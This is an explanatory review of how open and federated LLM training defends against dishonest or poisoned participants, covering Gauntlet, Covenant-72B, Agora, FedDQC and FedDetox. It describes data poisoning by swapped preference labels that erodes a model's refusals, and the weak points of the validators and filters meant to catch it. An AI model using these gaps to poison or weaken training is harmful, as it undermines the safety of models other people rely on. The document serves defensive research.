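Some language-model projects accept participants without checking who they are. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system that scores each participant's updates and pays for useful ones in cryptocurrency. A computer called a validator does the scoring. If $\theta$ is the current model, $\Delta_p$ is participant $p$'s update and $L(\theta,D)$ is the loss on a random sample of text $D$, the score is

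$$L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta_p,D),$$

where $\beta$ is a small step size. If the update lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. An update that raises the loss has a negative score.

These scores fluctuate from round to round, and the validators could evaluate only five participants per round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the participants evaluated in each round and updates each one's long-term rating, which works like a chess rating.

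Participants can see one another's updates, so a dishonest one could copy another's and be paid without training. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each participant some text to train on in every round. The validator then checks whether the update lowers the loss more on that text than on a random sample, records +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average. The average should be positive for a participant that has trained on its assigned text and close to zero for one that has ignored it. Gauntlet multiplies this average by the long-term rating, so a copied update earns little even if it lowers the loss.

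The system also runs checks that need less computation, looking for updates that arrive late, have the wrong format or come from a model that is out of sync. Each failure cuts the participant's running average by a quarter. Only the 15 participants with the highest scores then contribute to the combined update, with equal weight. Before combining their updates, the system rescales them to the same length so that no participant can dominate by sending very large values. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may still go undetected, and that a bad update can do harm before its sender's score falls.

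### What the open runs produced

Gauntlet's first large run trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. The model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, the same as a conventionally trained model. On two other tests, the models were within half a point of each other. The comparison is approximate because participants could process more text than the organisers suggested. Gauntlet's model was trained on an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens, and the conventional model on 120 billion.

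The paper doesn't report how many updates the system rejected in this run. In separate simulations, the rating correctly favoured a participant that processed twice as much text and penalised one that was three steps behind. No participant in these simulations had corrupted text.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants contributed at some point. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the system used updates from 16.9 of them, leaving out about 31%.

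That figure is not a rejection rate for bad updates, because the system accepted at most 20 updates per round and deliberately kept spare participants to replace any that dropped out. This limit must have excluded at least 4.4 updates per round on average, so the system turned down at most 3.1 while it still had room. The paper says that some submissions failed the checks or appeared to be of low quality, but it gives no breakdown by cause.

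The finished model was about as good as two models of similar size that were trained in data centres.

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional questions) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

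LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 but was trained on nearly twice as much text. The kind of text also differed between the models, so comparing their scores cannot establish whether open participation reduced accuracy, or by how much. Still, the scores show that unvetted participants can produce a model that is usable by the standards of a few years ago.

Another open project relied less on judging updates and more on limiting what outsiders could do. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of public text over 40 days. Each of the 330 contributing machines held only one section of the model. The company running the project verified their software before admitting them, and only its own machines calculated the averages. The training loss stayed close to that of a conventional run, even though machines left 607 times. This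 is good evidence that training can work on unreliable machines, but contributors had little opportunity to introduce bad data.

### Why these checks do not transfer to private data

Gauntlet can check assigned text because the validator has a copy of it. If a hospital trains on its own records, the validator cannot calculate the loss on them, and any loss the hospital reports could be false.

The other part of the score, the change in loss on a random sample of shared text, would still work. However, it favours participants whose data resemble that sample. Suppose a hospital's update lowers the loss by 0.5 on notes about a rare disease and raises it by 0.001 on everything else. If such notes make up one in a thousand of the validator's examples, the score is

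$$0.001\times0.5-0.999\times0.001\approx-0.0005.$$

The update is very useful to patients with the disease, but Gauntlet would count it as harmful. Other detection methods also confuse rare data with wrong data.

Gauntlet also depends on all participants having the same model. In an earlier version, Lidin and colleagues let the models drift apart and found they could no longer tell whether a difference in loss came from the update or from the drift. Without a server, the models always differ somewhat, so each participant would have to judge updates against its own model.

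### Fine-tuning on participants' own text

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished language model further on a smaller dataset, is closer to the situation of hospitals or companies with private data. Studies of fine-tuning so far use a server and mostly artificial errors.

Du, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FedDQC*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on questions and answers after replacing half of them with low-quality versions. With data divided evenly among participants, accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, fell from 75.0% to 68.1%. On AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five possible answers, it fell from 29.9% to 20.5%, about the same as guessing.

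Their remedy, FedDQC, scores each example by how much the question helps the model to predict the answer:

$$L(a)-L(a\mid q),$$

where $L(a)$ is the loss on the answer alone and $L(a\mid q)$ is the loss when the model also sees the question. If the loss falls from 40 to 25, the score is 15. If the answer belongs to a different question, the loss might fall only from 40 to 39. Participants calculate the scores themselves, which takes about 1% of the training time, and discard the examples with the lowest scores. Training then proceeds from high-scoring examples to lower-scoring ones.

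FedDQC restored accuracy to 75.1% on PubMedQA and 29.0% on AQUA-RAT. On PubMedQA, discarding examples accounted for about 4.4 of the seven points gained, and the order of training for the other 2.6. Du and colleagues also tried FedDQC on real conversations between users and chatbots. A model trained on the best 70% of the conversations scored 4.78 out of 10 for the quality of its replies, compared with 4.48 for one trained on all of them. They attribute the difference to low-quality conversations in the data, but FedDQC also helped when no bad examples had been added, so the order of training could explain some of the gain.

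FedDQC needs only a model and the participant's own data, so it could probably run without a server. But it measures whether an answer fits its question, not whether the answer is true or harmless, so a clear, well-written answer to a dangerous request would score highly.

*FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of harmful examples on preference tuning. Each example in preference tuning contains a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. Ten participants fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already refused most harmful requests. About 40% of their examples were harmful, and many of these were made by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, which amounts to label flipping.

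In FedDetox, each participant runs a small classifier that looks for unsafe requests. When the classifier finds one, a standard refusal becomes the preferred answer and the harmful reply becomes the rejected one. The table compares the model before and after fine-tuning on the harmful mixture.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Without a defence | With FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded (AdvBench) | 10.8% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
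| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 46.9% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.6% | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.7% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

The share of harmful requests that succeeded almost tripled, but an operator who tested only general knowledge would have seen a loss of less than two points. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone also lowered the mathematics score, to 56.8%, so bad data did not cause all of the other losses.

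Simply deleting the examples the classifier flagged reduced the success rate of harmful requests only to 25.6%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model needs explicit examples of refusals. The classifier may also have missed some harmful examples, and fine-tuning on harmless text may weaken refusals by itself.

Filtering examples relies on participants to run the filter honestly. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) instead identifies contaminated participants from their updates. It assumes that good participants' updates share a simple structure and that contaminated ones deviate from it. The method detected contaminated participants accurately, but the experiments used only a text-copying task, which is much simpler than answering medical questions or refusing dangerous requests.
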